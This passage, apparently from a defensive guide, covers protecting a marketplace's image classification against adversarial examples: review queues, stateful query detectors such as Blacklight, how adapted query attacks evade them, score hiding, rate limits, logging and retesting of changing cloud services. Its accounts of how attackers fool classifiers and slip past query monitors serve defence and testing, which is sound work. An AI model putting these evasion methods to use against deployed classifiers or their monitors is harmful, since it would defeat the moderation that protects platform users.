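| Attacks | 1,000 | 900 |
| Ordinary photographs | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

About 8.3% of the photographs in the queue are attacks, so reviewers see about eleven false alarms for each attack. The assumed attack rate is plausible for a platform with a spam problem. Yuan and colleagues found one altered pornographic advertisement in about 930 images on two Chinese platforms. At a tenth of the assumed rate, attacks would make up less than 1% of the queue.

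The false-alarm rate matters more here than the catch rate. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would add 100 attacks to the queue, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove almost 5,000 ordinary photographs. For attacks to make up half the queue, the false-alarm rate could be no higher than 0.09% of ordinary photographs.

Reviewing a queue can be affordable even when most of it is false alarms. If a reviewer takes 20 seconds per photograph and costs $20 an hour, the 10,890 photographs take about 60 hours and cost $1,200, or $1.34 for each attack caught. In the test by Cha and colleagues, mild JPEG compression changed Amazon's first label 25% of the time. An alarm that misfired on ordinary photographs at that rate would need almost 1,400 hours of review a month. Requiring identical labels from three providers would be far worse, with around 950,000 false alarms.

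### Choosing what people see

A photograph is worth reviewing when the chance that it is an attack, multiplied by the cost of missing an attack, exceeds the cost of the review. At 11 cents per review, a flagged photograph is worth reviewing if a missed attack costs more than $1.34. After the alarm has removed 900 attacks, about one in 9,900 of the remaining photographs is an attack, so reviewing an unflagged photograph is worthwhile only if a missed attack costs more than about $1,100. Reviewing a small random sample is still useful for measuring ordinary errors, but it will catch few attacks.

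The threshold should therefore depend on how much harm a wrong label could cause. The marketplace can publish a listing that might have a bicycle filed under motorcycles and correct it after a complaint, but when any model returns a weapon label, even with a low score, it can hold the listing until a person checks it. Thresholds also need to be adjusted occasionally, because Chen and colleagues found that providers' scores can shift while their labels stay the same.

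Information from outside the image can shorten the queue, and an attacker can't change it by altering pixels. Suppose 60% of attacks but only 10% of ordinary photographs come from new accounts. If reviewers check only the alarms from new accounts, 540 of the 1,539 photographs they see are attacks, or 35% instead of 8.3%. But they miss the 360 flagged attacks from older accounts, so this restriction suits less harmful categories. The marketplace can use the listing's text and price in the same way.

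A camera or editing program can attach a provenance record, which is a cryptographically signed account of where a picture came from and how it has changed. Zhang and colleagues mention checks of this kind, which tie an image to the device that captured it, as a hypothetical solution. A valid signature from a camera would rule out later changes to the file, but someone could photograph an altered picture from a print or screen, and adversarial changes can survive being photographed. A missing record is only weak evidence of an attack as long as many honest sellers upload pictures without one.

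### How well people cope

A person can, by definition, still recognise what an adversarial example shows, so reviewers only need to say what is in the photograph and don't have to find the alteration. A reviewer who sees a knife can reject the listing without knowing why the service missed it. The marketplace should hide the service's answer until the reviewer has decided, because a confident label could influence someone working quickly.

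There is little direct evidence on how moderators handle such pictures. Zhang and colleagues say that attentive people could notice some of their changes, but they did not test this with reviewers. People also tend to make the same errors. Toups and colleagues compared dermatologists with medical image classifiers and found that the dermatologists' successes and failures coincided even more than the models' did. Skin disease is much harder to recognise than a bicycle, but the result suggests that a second reviewer may help less than if reviewers' errors were independent.

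A long run of false alarms may also lead reviewers to approve photographs by habit. The marketplace can measure this by adding known altered photographs to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 80%, they stop 720 of the 900 attacks in the example, and the whole process catches 72% of attacks instead of 90%.

### When to run the model in-house

A customer that runs its own model gains much of the control that a cloud service does not offer. It can use adversarial training, keep one version for as long as it likes, and replay an incident with the exact input the model received. It can also compute gradients, which lets it test the model against a much stronger attack than it could run on a rented service. Voting over a hundred noisy copies of an image takes computing time, but the customer pays no fee per call.

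In-house models suit narrow tasks with serious consequences, such as detecting a few kinds of prohibited goods, especially if the customer has many labelled examples and staff who can maintain the model. A small company that needs thousands of general labels will probably do better with a cloud service. The open model in the table above beat two of the three paid services on FER+, but came last on RAFDB and EXPW. On COCO, a free detector scored 0.40, while Microsoft's service scored 0.475. Open models have improved greatly since then, so a customer should repeat the comparison on its own photographs.

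With public weights, an attacker can compute the same gradients and make unlimited attempts without leaving a trace in a provider's logs. Even if the customer fine-tunes the model and keeps the new weights secret, it should test the model as if the attacker had them.

Adversarial training reduces this risk but does not remove it. The query attack by Liu and colleagues, which did not use the model's weights, fooled an adversarially trained network on almost half of the photographs. A marketplace could reasonably keep a cloud service for general labels, add an adversarially trained model for weapons and other high-risk goods, and send images to a reviewer when the two disagree.

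## Monitoring queries and limiting what callers learn

In a query attack, the attacker has to submit many versions of the same photograph, so a marketplace that compares each upload with recent ones may notice twenty nearly identical bicycles, even if each picture looks ordinary on its own. Researchers call this stateful detection, because the detector keeps a record, or state, of earlier queries. It catches most attacks that aren't designed to evade it, but researchers have defeated the best-known detectors by adapting their attacks.

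### Comparing a user's pictures with one another

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes a detector that stores each user's recent queries and calculates the average distance between a new image and the 50 most similar stored ones. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

The researchers trained a network to convert each picture into 256 numbers, which are similar for pictures that look alike to people. Comparing pictures pixel by pixel would work badly, because a slight rotation changes most pixel values. The numbers also take up less space than the pictures. For a user who sent 1,800 pictures a minute for 100 hours, they would fill about 5.5 GB, which the researchers estimated would cost 14 cents a month to store.

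The researchers set the detector's threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would raise an alarm, then ran two label-only attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Both attacks eventually produced the chosen wrong label every time, but one triggered an average of 288 alarms per picture and the other 6,377. If the defender closes an account at each alarm, the attacker needs roughly that many accounts. The researchers also adapted the attacks to evade the detector, but the most effective version still triggered 97 alarms.

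### Fingerprints shared across accounts

Closing accounts achieves little if the attacker can easily open more. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, therefore compared each query with those from every account and refused to answer suspicious ones. They published the final version of the work in 2022. Their detector creates a short fingerprint of each picture:

1. It divides every colour value by 50 and drops the remainder, which removes most small changes. The values 120, 64 and 210 become 2, 1 and 4, and so do 123, 60 and 210.
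2. It takes every run of 50 consecutive values, or 20 for some small pictures, and converts each run into a code using a one-way function and a secret key. Identical runs get identical codes, but nobody can easily work back from a code to the pixels.
3. It keeps the 50 highest-ranking codes as the fingerprint. A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,479 runs, so the fingerprint records only a tiny sample of them.
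4. It raises an alarm if more than 25 of the 50 codes match those of any one earlier picture.

Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight with five attacks on four research models. Blacklight detected every attack, on average within 2 to 7 queries for four of them and within 19 to 48 for the fifth. When it refused to answer the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. On the same CIFAR-10 model, attackers who continued after each alarm beat the 2019 detector 78% to 100% of the time. That detector flagged fewer than 2% of their queries because it cleared its history after every alarm.

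Each fingerprint takes 1,600 bytes, so a marketplace that receives a million photographs a month could store a month's fingerprints in only 1.6 GB. Searching 100,000 fingerprints took a few milliseconds.

False alarms are a bigger problem than the original tests suggested. Li, Shan and colleagues reported a rate below 0.1%, but they measured it on collections of unrelated pictures. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) ran two tests, each giving Blacklight 100 sequences of ordinary stills from fixed cameras. It flagged all 100 sequences in one test and 96 in the other. Adjusting its settings removed these false alarms but cut the share of attacks it detected from 100% to 53% and 41%.

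Honest sellers also upload similar pictures. They photograph a bicycle several times from the same spot, reuse the old photograph when they list it again, or use the manufacturer's picture. A marketplace could ignore exact copies, since an attacker learns little by repeating a picture, and set a higher alarm threshold for photographs within a single listing. It should measure false alarms on its own uploads before it refuses any uploads.

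### Attacks adapted to the detector

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) adapted six query attacks to four detectors, including the two described above. The table shows some of the results on ImageNet, with 100 pictures per attack. Query counts are averages over successful attacks. PIHA is another fingerprint detector.

| Detector | What the attacker sees and wants | Success before adapting | Success after adapting | Queries after adapting |
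|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | scores, chosen label | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| Blacklight | scores, any wrong label | 0% | 84% | 173 |
| Blacklight | label only, chosen label | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |
| Blacklight | label only, any wrong label | 0% | 93% | 1,006 |
| PIHA | label only, any wrong label | 0% | 100% | 1,892 |

The detectors made attacks more expensive, but Feng and colleagues estimated that the extra queries cost only $1 to $18 per picture. The 2019 detector did even worse against faster attacks published since then, which needed only two or three accounts to get past it, compared with the 97 alarms of 2019.

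The adapted attacks still worked against stricter settings and combined defences. On small pictures, a stricter matching threshold raised Blacklight's false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, yet every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. For a marketplace with a million uploads a month, that increase would mean about 9,000 false alarms instead of 2,000. When Blacklight and PIHA ran together, the attacks succeeded between 63% and 95% of the time.

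The 2026 results are no better for Blacklight. Liu and colleagues, whose label-only attack took about 20 calls on commercial services, found that Blacklight detected 95% to 100% of attacks that had not been adapted to it, but none of those they had adapted.

An attack that needs only 20 calls may also escape detection without trying to, because it gives the detector few queries to examine. Li, Shan and colleagues simulated much faster attacks by giving Blacklight only a sample of each attack's queries. With 50 queries, it detected at least 89% of attacks of every kind. With 10, it detected at least 91% of attacks of three kinds, but only 48% and 31% of the other two.

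### Newer detectors

Since 2024, researchers have tried to make detection harder to avoid by examining whole sequences of queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new picture to the most similar earlier ones and examines the pattern of links. An attack tends to produce a cluster of variants, then a step to a new starting point and another cluster, a pattern that ordinary uploads don't form.

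Adapted attacks succeeded 4.08% of the time against this detector, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. Its false-alarm rate was 0.04%, or about 400 false alarms a month for the marketplace. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested it with adaptation methods that others had developed for earlier detectors, so an attacker who studied this detector's weaknesses might do better.

Lee and colleagues also track the service's scores over time. During an attack, the original label's score tends to follow a trend because each query builds on earlier answers, whereas scores for a series of camera stills vary without a trend. Their detector finds groups of similar pictures, then applies a statistical test for a trend in their scores. In each of two tests, it identified all 100 attack sequences and raised no false alarms on 300 ordinary ones. A marketplace could apply the same test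 without showing sellers any scores, since it receives them from the service. However, it would have gaps in its data if a label dropped off the service's list.

The detector needs at least 15 similar queries before it can run the statistical test. On ImageNet, it took an average of 45 queries to identify an attack, so a 20-call attack would often finish before being detected.

Its resistance to adapted attacks is also uncertain. None succeeded within 50,000 queries, but Lee and colleagues tested only 20 pictures from each of two collections. Their adapted attacks also failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98% with the same two methods. Their 2026 versions may therefore have been weaker or faced a stricter limit on visible changes.

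*AdvQDet* (2024) keeps the older approach of finding the most similar earlier query and uses adversarial training to improve the comparison. Any similarity-based detector that recognises more distant variants as related will also match more unrelated pictures. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) describes this trade-off mathematically and derives upper bounds on the detection rate for a broad class of such detectors.

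### Attacks that never appear in the customer's logs

A transfer attack may need only one upload, which leaves the detector nothing to compare it with. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining stateful detection with an adversarially trained model. In their test, such a model cut the success of a simple transfer attack from 74% to 14%, about its error rate on unaltered pictures. Adversarial training also raised that error rate, from 7.8% to 14.6%. A cloud customer could use an adversarially trained model only as a second check.

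The marketplace also cannot see trial queries that an attacker makes from a practice account. If the finished picture fails on the marketplace, the attacker may upload a few more versions, but these may be too few to trigger an alarm.

The provider could monitor queries from all its customers, but it has less reason to treat them as suspicious. The provider of a moderation service, for example, expects to receive prohibited images. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) note that the commercial services attacked in earlier research did not appear to monitor queries for inappropriate content.

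Monitoring by the provider could also interfere with a customer's other defences. Randomized smoothing sends a hundred or more noisy copies of one picture, so it looks much like a query attack. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Blacklight flagged 97% of sequences of noisy copies on CIFAR-10 and 76% on ImageNet. A provider that refused such queries would need to exempt customers who use this defence, and an attacker might apply for the same exemption. Before relying on repeated calls, a customer should ask whether the provider limits similar queries.

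### Showing callers less

The marketplace can also limit what sellers learn from each attempt by hiding scores, though this mainly helps against attackers who need one particular label. In the 2018 tests by Ilyas and colleagues, an attacker who saw only the top label needed over 200 times as many calls to force a chosen label as one who saw all the scores. But the attack by Liu and colleagues needs no scores and takes about 20 calls if any wrong label will do.

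Rounding has a smaller effect. In the earlier two-pixel photograph example, the first pair of scores, 0.804 and 0.796, becomes 0.80 and 0.80 when rounded to two decimal places, so the attacker learns nothing from it. The second pair, 0.812 and 0.788, becomes 0.81 and 0.79, so the attacker can still tell which way to change the picture. Even very coarse scores are enough for an attack that only needs to know whether the service flagged the picture. Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a commercial detector of explicit images that returned only whole numbers from 1 to 5. An existing label-only method took 225 calls to produce changes with a median size of 32/255.

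Adding random noise to the scores makes each measurement less reliable, but an attacker can repeat the measurement and take the average. If the true difference between two scores is 0.008 and the marketplace adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each, the attacker would need to repeat the measurement about 12 times to reduce the typical error to half that difference. A score-based attack then needs about 12 times as many queries, but the noise has no effect on an attacker who uses only the label.

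Small random changes to the picture itself can affect both kinds of attack, because they can also change the label near a decision boundary. Li, Shan and colleagues measured this effect indirectly by adding random noise to every query in their attacks on a CIFAR-10 model. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Attack | Almost no noise | Typical change of 2.5 levels | Typical change of 13 levels |
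|---|---|---|---|
| NES, using scores | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump, label only | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Boundary, label only | 90% | 45% | 0% |

A marketplace that added the same noise before calling the service would disturb these attacks in much the same way. But each figure comes from only 20 runs on tiny pictures, and the attacks did not compensate for the noise. An attacker could average repeated answers here too, though this would take more uploads, which the marketplace could notice. The noise would also do little against a picture finished in a practice account, because a change of 8 or 16 levels would probably survive random changes of 2 or 3.

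Another approach is to alter the scores to mislead the attacker about which changes help. If the top label stays the same, this doesn't affect label-only attacks either. Two further proposals, *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), also target attacks that use scores.

Returning a random label to a suspected attacker would affect label-only attacks, but the marketplace would be making mistakes on purpose. Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker could submit an unaltered picture twice and receive a wrong label the second time. It makes more sense to hold a suspicious upload for a moderator and tell the seller only that the listing is under review, which delays the answer and reveals little. Similarly, Chen and colleagues suggest waiting for a random number of further queries before closing an account, so the attacker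 can't tell which picture triggered the alarm.

### What a flagged picture costs the attacker

The price of calls makes query attacks look almost free, but an attacker on a moderated platform has more to lose than the price of a call. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that the true cost depends mainly on how many pictures the classifier flags as prohibited, because these can lead to an account's suspension:

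cost = all queries × cost of a query + flagged queries × cost of a flag

They found that at least half the queries in existing label-only attacks on an ImageNet classifier were flagged. They then developed attacks that cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, in some cases by making hundreds of times as many queries in total.

The researchers tested both attacks on a commercial detector of explicit images, using 200 ImageNet pictures that another classifier had labelled explicit. The original attack needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged. The new one needed 311, but only 79 were flagged. If every query costs the attacker 1 cent and each flagged query costs a further $1, the original attack costs about $174 and the new one $82. The changes to the pictures were visible, but the pictures still showed the same content.

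Suppose an honest seller on a marketplace uploads 50 photographs a year and the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of them, independently of one another. The table compares three policies for deciding when to suspend an account.

| Flagged uploads before suspension | Accounts needed, original attack | Accounts needed, new attack | Honest sellers suspended in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 172 | 79 | 22% |
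| 3 | 58 | 27 | 0.2% |
| 7 | 25 | 12 | almost none |

The seven-flag policy uses the same threshold as Meta, which restricts an account for a day after seven violations, according to Debenedetti and colleagues. Suspending sellers after one flag would punish far too many honest people. Three flags would be a reasonable threshold if errors were independent, but the classifier may wrongly flag a seller of toy guns repeatedly. A moderator should therefore confirm the violations before the marketplace suspends anyone.

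Attacks that need fewer queries weaken this defence. Even if the classifier flagged all 20 uploads in an attack like that of Liu and colleagues, the attacker would need only three accounts under the policy of seven, or seven accounts under the policy of three. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a defender, which is a sensible objection to the older attacks but a weaker one to an attack that takes 20. Researchers are also still improving the attacks. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) adapts a range of existing ones to use fewer of the queries that attackers most need to avoid.

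Counting flagged uploads works only when the attacker starts with something prohibited. If a seller wants a bicycle filed under motorcycles, every failed attempt looks like an ordinary bicycle listing and breaks no rule. The marketplace then has to rely on noticing that the uploaded pictures are similar.

### Rate limits and account checks

Some platforms set upload limits too high to slow an attack much. Debenedetti and colleagues cite Facebook's limit of 1,000 photographs per album and Twitter's limit of 2,400 posts a day. A second-hand marketplace can set a much lower limit, because few private sellers list many items at once.

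If the marketplace allowed a new account ten uploads a day, the 20-call attack would take two days, the 311-query attack about a month and an attack of 49,624 calls more than 13 years. An attacker with twelve accounts could finish the 311-query attack in three days, so the limit depends on checks that stop one person from opening many accounts. Chen and colleagues suggest requiring a valid payment card or phone number. The marketplace can also apply one limit across accounts that share a card, phone number or bank account for payouts. Established sellers could have higher limits, as long as the marketplace watches for accounts that suddenly change behaviour.

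None of this restricts a practice account at the provider.

### What to log, and for how long

An investigator needs to reconstruct what the seller uploaded, what the service received and what it returned. The marketplace also needs enough history to connect attempts made on different days. Keeping everything indefinitely would create a privacy risk, because photographs can show faces, homes and number plates, and their metadata may include a location. Data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR require organisations to delete or anonymise personal data once they no longer need it, but organisations generally choose and justify the retention period themselves.

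The periods below are starting points for a marketplace to adjust with legal advice.

| Record | Purpose | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Account, time, network address and outcome of each upload | connecting attempts and counting flagged uploads | 90 days |
| Fingerprint of the picture sent to the service | finding near-copies across accounts | 30 to 90 days |
| Original file and the processed copy sent to the service | replaying an incident | while the listing is live, then 30 days |
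| Labels, scores, thresholds and any model version number | explaining an error and noticing changes in the service | 12 months, without account details after 90 days |
| Alarms and moderators' decisions | measuring false alarms and handling appeals | 12 months |
| Files and records from a confirmed attack | evidence | until the case and any appeal are closed |

The marketplace should keep the processed copy because the original may not reproduce the error if the copy was cropped, shrunk or had noise added. If the marketplace adds noise, it can instead save the random seed and software version and use them to recreate the copy. It can delete location data from the original early, but needs to keep the rotation flag, which affects how the service reads the picture. Separate rules on reporting and storing some illegal images override these periods.

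Longer histories make slow attacks harder. Li, Shan and colleagues calculated that, even with daily deletion of Blacklight's fingerprints, the fastest of their attacks would take about three years if the attacker waited for the next deletion after each refusal. Keeping a month's history would lengthen the wait further, but would also make new uploads more likely to match a stored picture by accident. The calculation predates the adapted attacks, which don't need to wait.

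Fingerprints reveal much less than photographs, though they probably still count as personal data while they are linked to an account. The marketplace should store the secret key separately and change it regularly. Once it deletes an old key, nobody can check whether a photograph matches the fingerprints made with that key. Using both the old and new keys for a few weeks at each change prevents a gap in detection.

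## Testing a service that cannot be inspected and may change

A customer who can't inspect a cloud vision service's model can still send pictures through its own application and record what happens to them. The calls cost little. The difficulty is in choosing pictures that resemble real attacks, sending enough of them to support a conclusion, and noticing when the provider has replaced the model and made the old results useless.

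### Building the test

Public image collections poorly predict how a service will handle a particular customer's pictures. Microsoft's *Characteristics and limitations for using Image Analysis* recommends that customers collect their own evaluation images, have people label them, and use the errors to set the confidence threshold. A marketplace could start with 300 recent uploads, including harmless images that are hard to classify, such as toy guns, and build several test sets from them.

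| Set | Contents | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | the 300 photographs, unaltered | wrong labels and false alarms |
| Corrupted | copies with noise, blur, rotation and compression, each at three fixed strengths | resistance to visible edits |
| Transferred | copies altered on surrogate models, at two perturbation budgets | resistance to attacks prepared elsewhere |
| Queried | copies improved step by step from the application's answers | monitoring, upload limits and the effect of hiding scores |

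The marketplace can use the many published attacks in open-source libraries such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Foolbox instead of writing its own. It needs to adapt them to its defences, because testing a filter with attacks that weren't designed to bypass it makes the filter look much more effective than it is. It should also include a recent attack, because older ones are much less effective against newer multimodal models.

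The first three sets contain 15 versions of each photograph, 4,500 pictures in total. Query attacks averaging 20 calls each would add about 6,000 calls. The whole test would cost around $10 at Amazon's list price. Voting over 120 noisy copies of each picture would raise the cost to over $1,200, so the marketplace might test such a defence on a smaller sample.

The marketplace should run each test picture twice, once directly through the service and once through a private copy of the whole application with every defence switched on. The direct run shows how the model classifies the picture, and the full run shows whether the marketplace's defences help. Using a private copy also keeps test pictures out of the live fingerprint store, where they could trigger alarms about real sellers.

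In the full run, the marketplace should record what happened to each listing. A wrong label does little damage if the listing goes to a moderator, but it is a serious failure if a weapon is published as a result. The marketplace should count wrong automatic decisions separately from referrals to people. It should also report how many unaltered photographs produced errors, so that ordinary errors don't inflate the attack success rate. Since an attacker needs only one altered version to succeed, the report should include the number of original photographs for which at least one did.

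Repeated testing can also make the results misleading. If engineers adjust thresholds until the application handles all 300 photographs correctly, the results will look better than its performance on new uploads, so they should keep some photographs aside for a final check. The provider may also use the photographs to train its models. AWS lets customers opt out of this, and a customer who sends the same test set every month has good reason to opt out.

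### How much a clean result proves

Suppose 100 attacks all fail. If the true success rate were 3%, each attack would fail with probability 0.97, and all 100 would fail with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A clean run of 100 is therefore compatible with a true rate of almost 3%. For n attacks without a success, the highest rate p that remains plausible at 95% confidence comes from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

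The table also shows how quickly a few successes raise the limit.

| Attacks tried | Successful attacks | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 5 | 10.2% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Even at a 3% rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have a 46% chance of at least one success.

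The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but altered copies of the same photograph are not. In a 2026 test, for example, two commercial detectors missed 100 altered explicit pictures made from only ten photographs. If the copies of each photograph tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to ten trials than to 100. It would then show only that the detectors catch fewer than about 26% of such pictures, not fewer than 3%. A marketplace learns more from testing one version each of 300 photographs than from testing 30 versions each of ten.

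Comparing results with a defence on and off is more sensitive when both runs use the same photographs. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 photographs without a filter and 30 with it. If each run used a different 100 photographs, a difference that large could easily arise by chance. If both runs used the same ones, the marketplace can look only at the photographs whose result changed. If the filter stopped 15 attacks that had worked and let through 5 that had failed, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, which is reasonable evidence that the filter helps.

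None of these limits applies to an attack the tester didn't try. A thousand failures of one method are very little evidence of whether another method would work.

### How services have changed

Cummaudo and colleagues tested the labelling services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft over 11 months in 2018 and 2019, sending the same pictures about every eight days. One of the three, which they did not identify, changed its top label for 16.19% of 1,650 personal photographs and 5.85% of 5,000 pictures from a public collection. Otherwise, top labels were mostly stable, and where the label stayed the same, its score typically moved by less than a millionth. Two services also suddenly changed the capitalisation of their labels, which would break any rule that compares text exactly.

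In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) measured the accuracy of commercial services on the same test sets in spring 2020 and again a year later. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of the 36 pairings of service and dataset, and sometimes it fell. Most of these changes involved speech or text. Of the 12 pairings that tested facial emotion recognition, only two changed by more than a point, according to the yearly figures in the later *HAPI* dataset. Microsoft's service improved from 81.4% to 84.4% on one set of faces, and Google's fell from 66.3% to 65.2% on another.

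Services that return lists of labels, the kind a marketplace would use, changed much more. *HAPI*, by Chen and colleagues, tracked commercial services from 2020 to 2022 and found shifts in over 60% of 63 combinations of service and dataset. Google's image labelling became 1% less accurate on one collection and 3.7% more accurate on another. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, Microsoft's accuracy rose by about 10% and Google's by 1%, while that of Everypixel, a smaller provider, fell by more than 20%. Everypixel was more accurate than Google in 2020 but less accurate by February 2022, so a customer who chose it after a single test in 2020 would have ended up with the worse service.

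A service's overall accuracy can stay almost the same even when many of its answers change. Over 70% of Everypixel's answers on COCO differed between the two dates, although this measure apparently counts a whole list as changed when a single label differs. Microsoft's emotion service changed about 3% of its answers on one set of faces with almost no change in accuracy, because new errors replaced old ones. If an update fixed errors on furniture but added the same number on weapons, overall accuracy would stay the same, but the service would be more dangerous for the marketplace.

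Confidence scores can change too. The largest change in *HAPI* was in Microsoft's speech service, whose confidence rose by 31.7% on one dataset while its accuracy fell by 1.5%. On COCO, no image service's average confidence changed by more than 3%, but even a small change can matter near a threshold. Suppose a marketplace reviews every photograph that scores below 80, and 5% of its million monthly uploads score between 80 and 83. If an update lowers every score by three points, moderators must check about 50,000 more photographs a month, which takes almost 280 hours at 20 seconds each.

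All these studies used ordinary pictures. No published work seems to have tracked how well one attack works against a commercial classifier over several updates, so it is unknown whether updates have generally made these services harder to fool. The closest evidence is from multimodal models, where one attack worked slightly better on Claude 4.7 than on Claude 4.6.

### Choosing a version

The three large providers give customers different amounts of control over which model answers.

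| Service | Choice of model in the request | Version in the response |
|---|---|---|
| Google label detection | "stable" by default, or "latest" | no |
| Amazon label detection | none | yes |
| Microsoft Image Analysis | a named version, or the latest by default | yes |

Microsoft documents the most control over model versions. Its *Computer Vision APIs (2023-10-01)* describes an optional setting for the model version. An earlier edition of the service introduced a similar setting, along with a field that reports which model answered. Customers who leave the setting alone get the newest model. They can avoid this by naming, or "pinning", a version, but only for as long as Microsoft keeps that version running. The whole service closes in 2028.

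Google's customers can only delay a model change. When Google released a new label model on 23 August 2024, Google Cloud said customers could try it as "latest" for 90 days before it became the default. They could then keep the old one as "legacy" for another 90 days, until about 19 February 2025. Google gave its new SafeSearch model the same schedule that December. Earlier periods were sometimes shorter. In October 2020, customers had 30 days to try a new label model before the planned switch.

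A policy change can also alter the labels. On 19 February 2020, Google stopped returning labels such as "man" and "woman" and began returning "person" instead, because it had concluded that a person's gender can't be inferred from appearance. The release note is dated the same day. Any customer's rule that looked for "woman" would have silently stopped matching.

Amazon's label detection has no setting for keeping an old model. In face search, however, a customer's collection of stored faces stays with the face model that was current when the customer created the collection, according to an answer on AWS's support forum, *AWS Rekognition Algorithm Changes*. Moving to a newer model is optional and requires processing every face again.

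A customer using a multimodal model should treat a reworded prompt like a new version of the model and rerun the test. If the model's answers to the same picture vary, the customer should send each picture several times.

### Noticing an update

If the service reports a version number, the customer can log it with every answer and run a full test when it changes. Google's customers can instead send the same unaltered photographs every day and compare the labels and scores with the previous day's.

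The set can be small. If an update changes the first label on a share q of photographs, the chance that a set of n includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 5.85% of first labels change, as Cummaudo and colleagues observed on the public pictures, a customer who tests 50 photographs would detect the change 95% of the time. Those changes accumulated over the whole study, so a single update may change fewer labels. If an update changes 1% of first labels, the customer needs 300 photographs for the same chance of detecting it. Comparing scores should reveal many updates sooner, since a new model will rarely reproduce the old scores to several decimal places.

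The comparison has to ignore harmless variation. One of the three services that Cummaudo and colleagues studied returned several labels tied for first place in 57% to 82% of pictures, depending on the set. A test that checks only the first label could report a change when two tied labels swap places. The customer can measure normal variation by sending the same photographs several times in the first week, then set the alarm threshold just above that level.

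Daily checks are worthwhile because a faulty model may be in use only briefly. Google switched its text detection to a new model on 2 May 2022, reverted to the old one by 5 May because of a bug, and completed the change on 20 May. A monthly test could easily have missed the faulty version, and an engineer investigating a complaint afterwards could not have reproduced the error. Testing 300 photographs a day costs about $9 a month at Amazon's price.

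Google's release notes may not record every change that customers notice. In *Model changes*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer reported that the service no longer found objects it had found around June 2021. Someone replied that the release notes showed no change to the default model. One complaint doesn't establish that Google changed anything, but if the customer had saved the service's earlier responses to a fixed set of photographs, comparing them with new ones would have shown whether it had.

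Google's customers can get early warning of a model change by sending the fixed set to both "stable" and "latest". When the results begin to differ, a new model has probably arrived, and the customer can run the full test on it before it becomes the default. When the results match again, Google has probably made the new model the default.

After an update, the customer should test the service separately with old and new attacks. Saved adversarial images show whether the model's behaviour has changed, but the new model may resist them only because they exploited details of the old one, so the customer needs new attacks to find out whether the application has become safer.

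A full retest can use many calls if the customer wants to know which categories changed. Chen and colleagues reduced the number by grouping test items by their correct label and difficulty, then spending more calls on groups where the service's answers varied. They measured this variation as:

σ² = 1 − Σ pⱼ²

Here pⱼ is the share of items in a group that receive label j. Suppose the service labels 98% of clear bicycle photographs "bicycle" and the rest "motorcycle", but splits 60 to 40 between the two labels on blurry ones. Then σ is about 0.20 for the clear photographs and 0.69 for the blurry ones. If the two groups are equally large, the best plan divides calls in proportion to σ, so the blurry photographs get about 78% of them. In tests on speech, text and face services, the method needed up to 90% fewer calls than random sampling to reach the same precision. Those tasks had few possible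 labels, so a marketplace would first need to translate the service's labels into its own categories.

### What providers disclose and permit

AWS publishes "service cards" that describe what some of its AI services are for and how it tests them. The card for Rekognition's face matching, current as of October 2024, treats robustness as a matter of natural variation, such as lighting, pose, blur and make-up. It acknowledges that some people will try to fool an identity check and suggests manual checks or a higher similarity threshold, but it gives no results for adversarial examples. It reports that in an outside laboratory's test on clear, well-lit photographs, the service recognised matching faces at least 99.97% of the time in every demographic group. A customer could easily mistake that figure for a measure of security. The card also warns that a change to the service may alter its outputs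 and advises customers to retest periodically.

In its release notes, Google says only that the 2024 label model is "improved" and that the new SafeSearch model will improve quality. It gives no accuracy figures and doesn't mention attacks. Google has been more informative about text detection. Before a 2021 update, Google Cloud's *Service announcements* warned that the distribution of confidence scores would change and included graphs of the old and new models' error rates at different thresholds. Similar graphs for labels would let customers adjust their thresholds before the model changes.

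Microsoft publishes a transparency note for Image Analysis and says such notes are meant to explain a system's limitations and the choices its owners can make. It leaves customers to measure performance on their own images. A buyer who needs evidence of resistance to attack will have to ask for it. It also helps to ask which attacks the provider tested, whether those attacks took its defences into account, and which model version the results describe.

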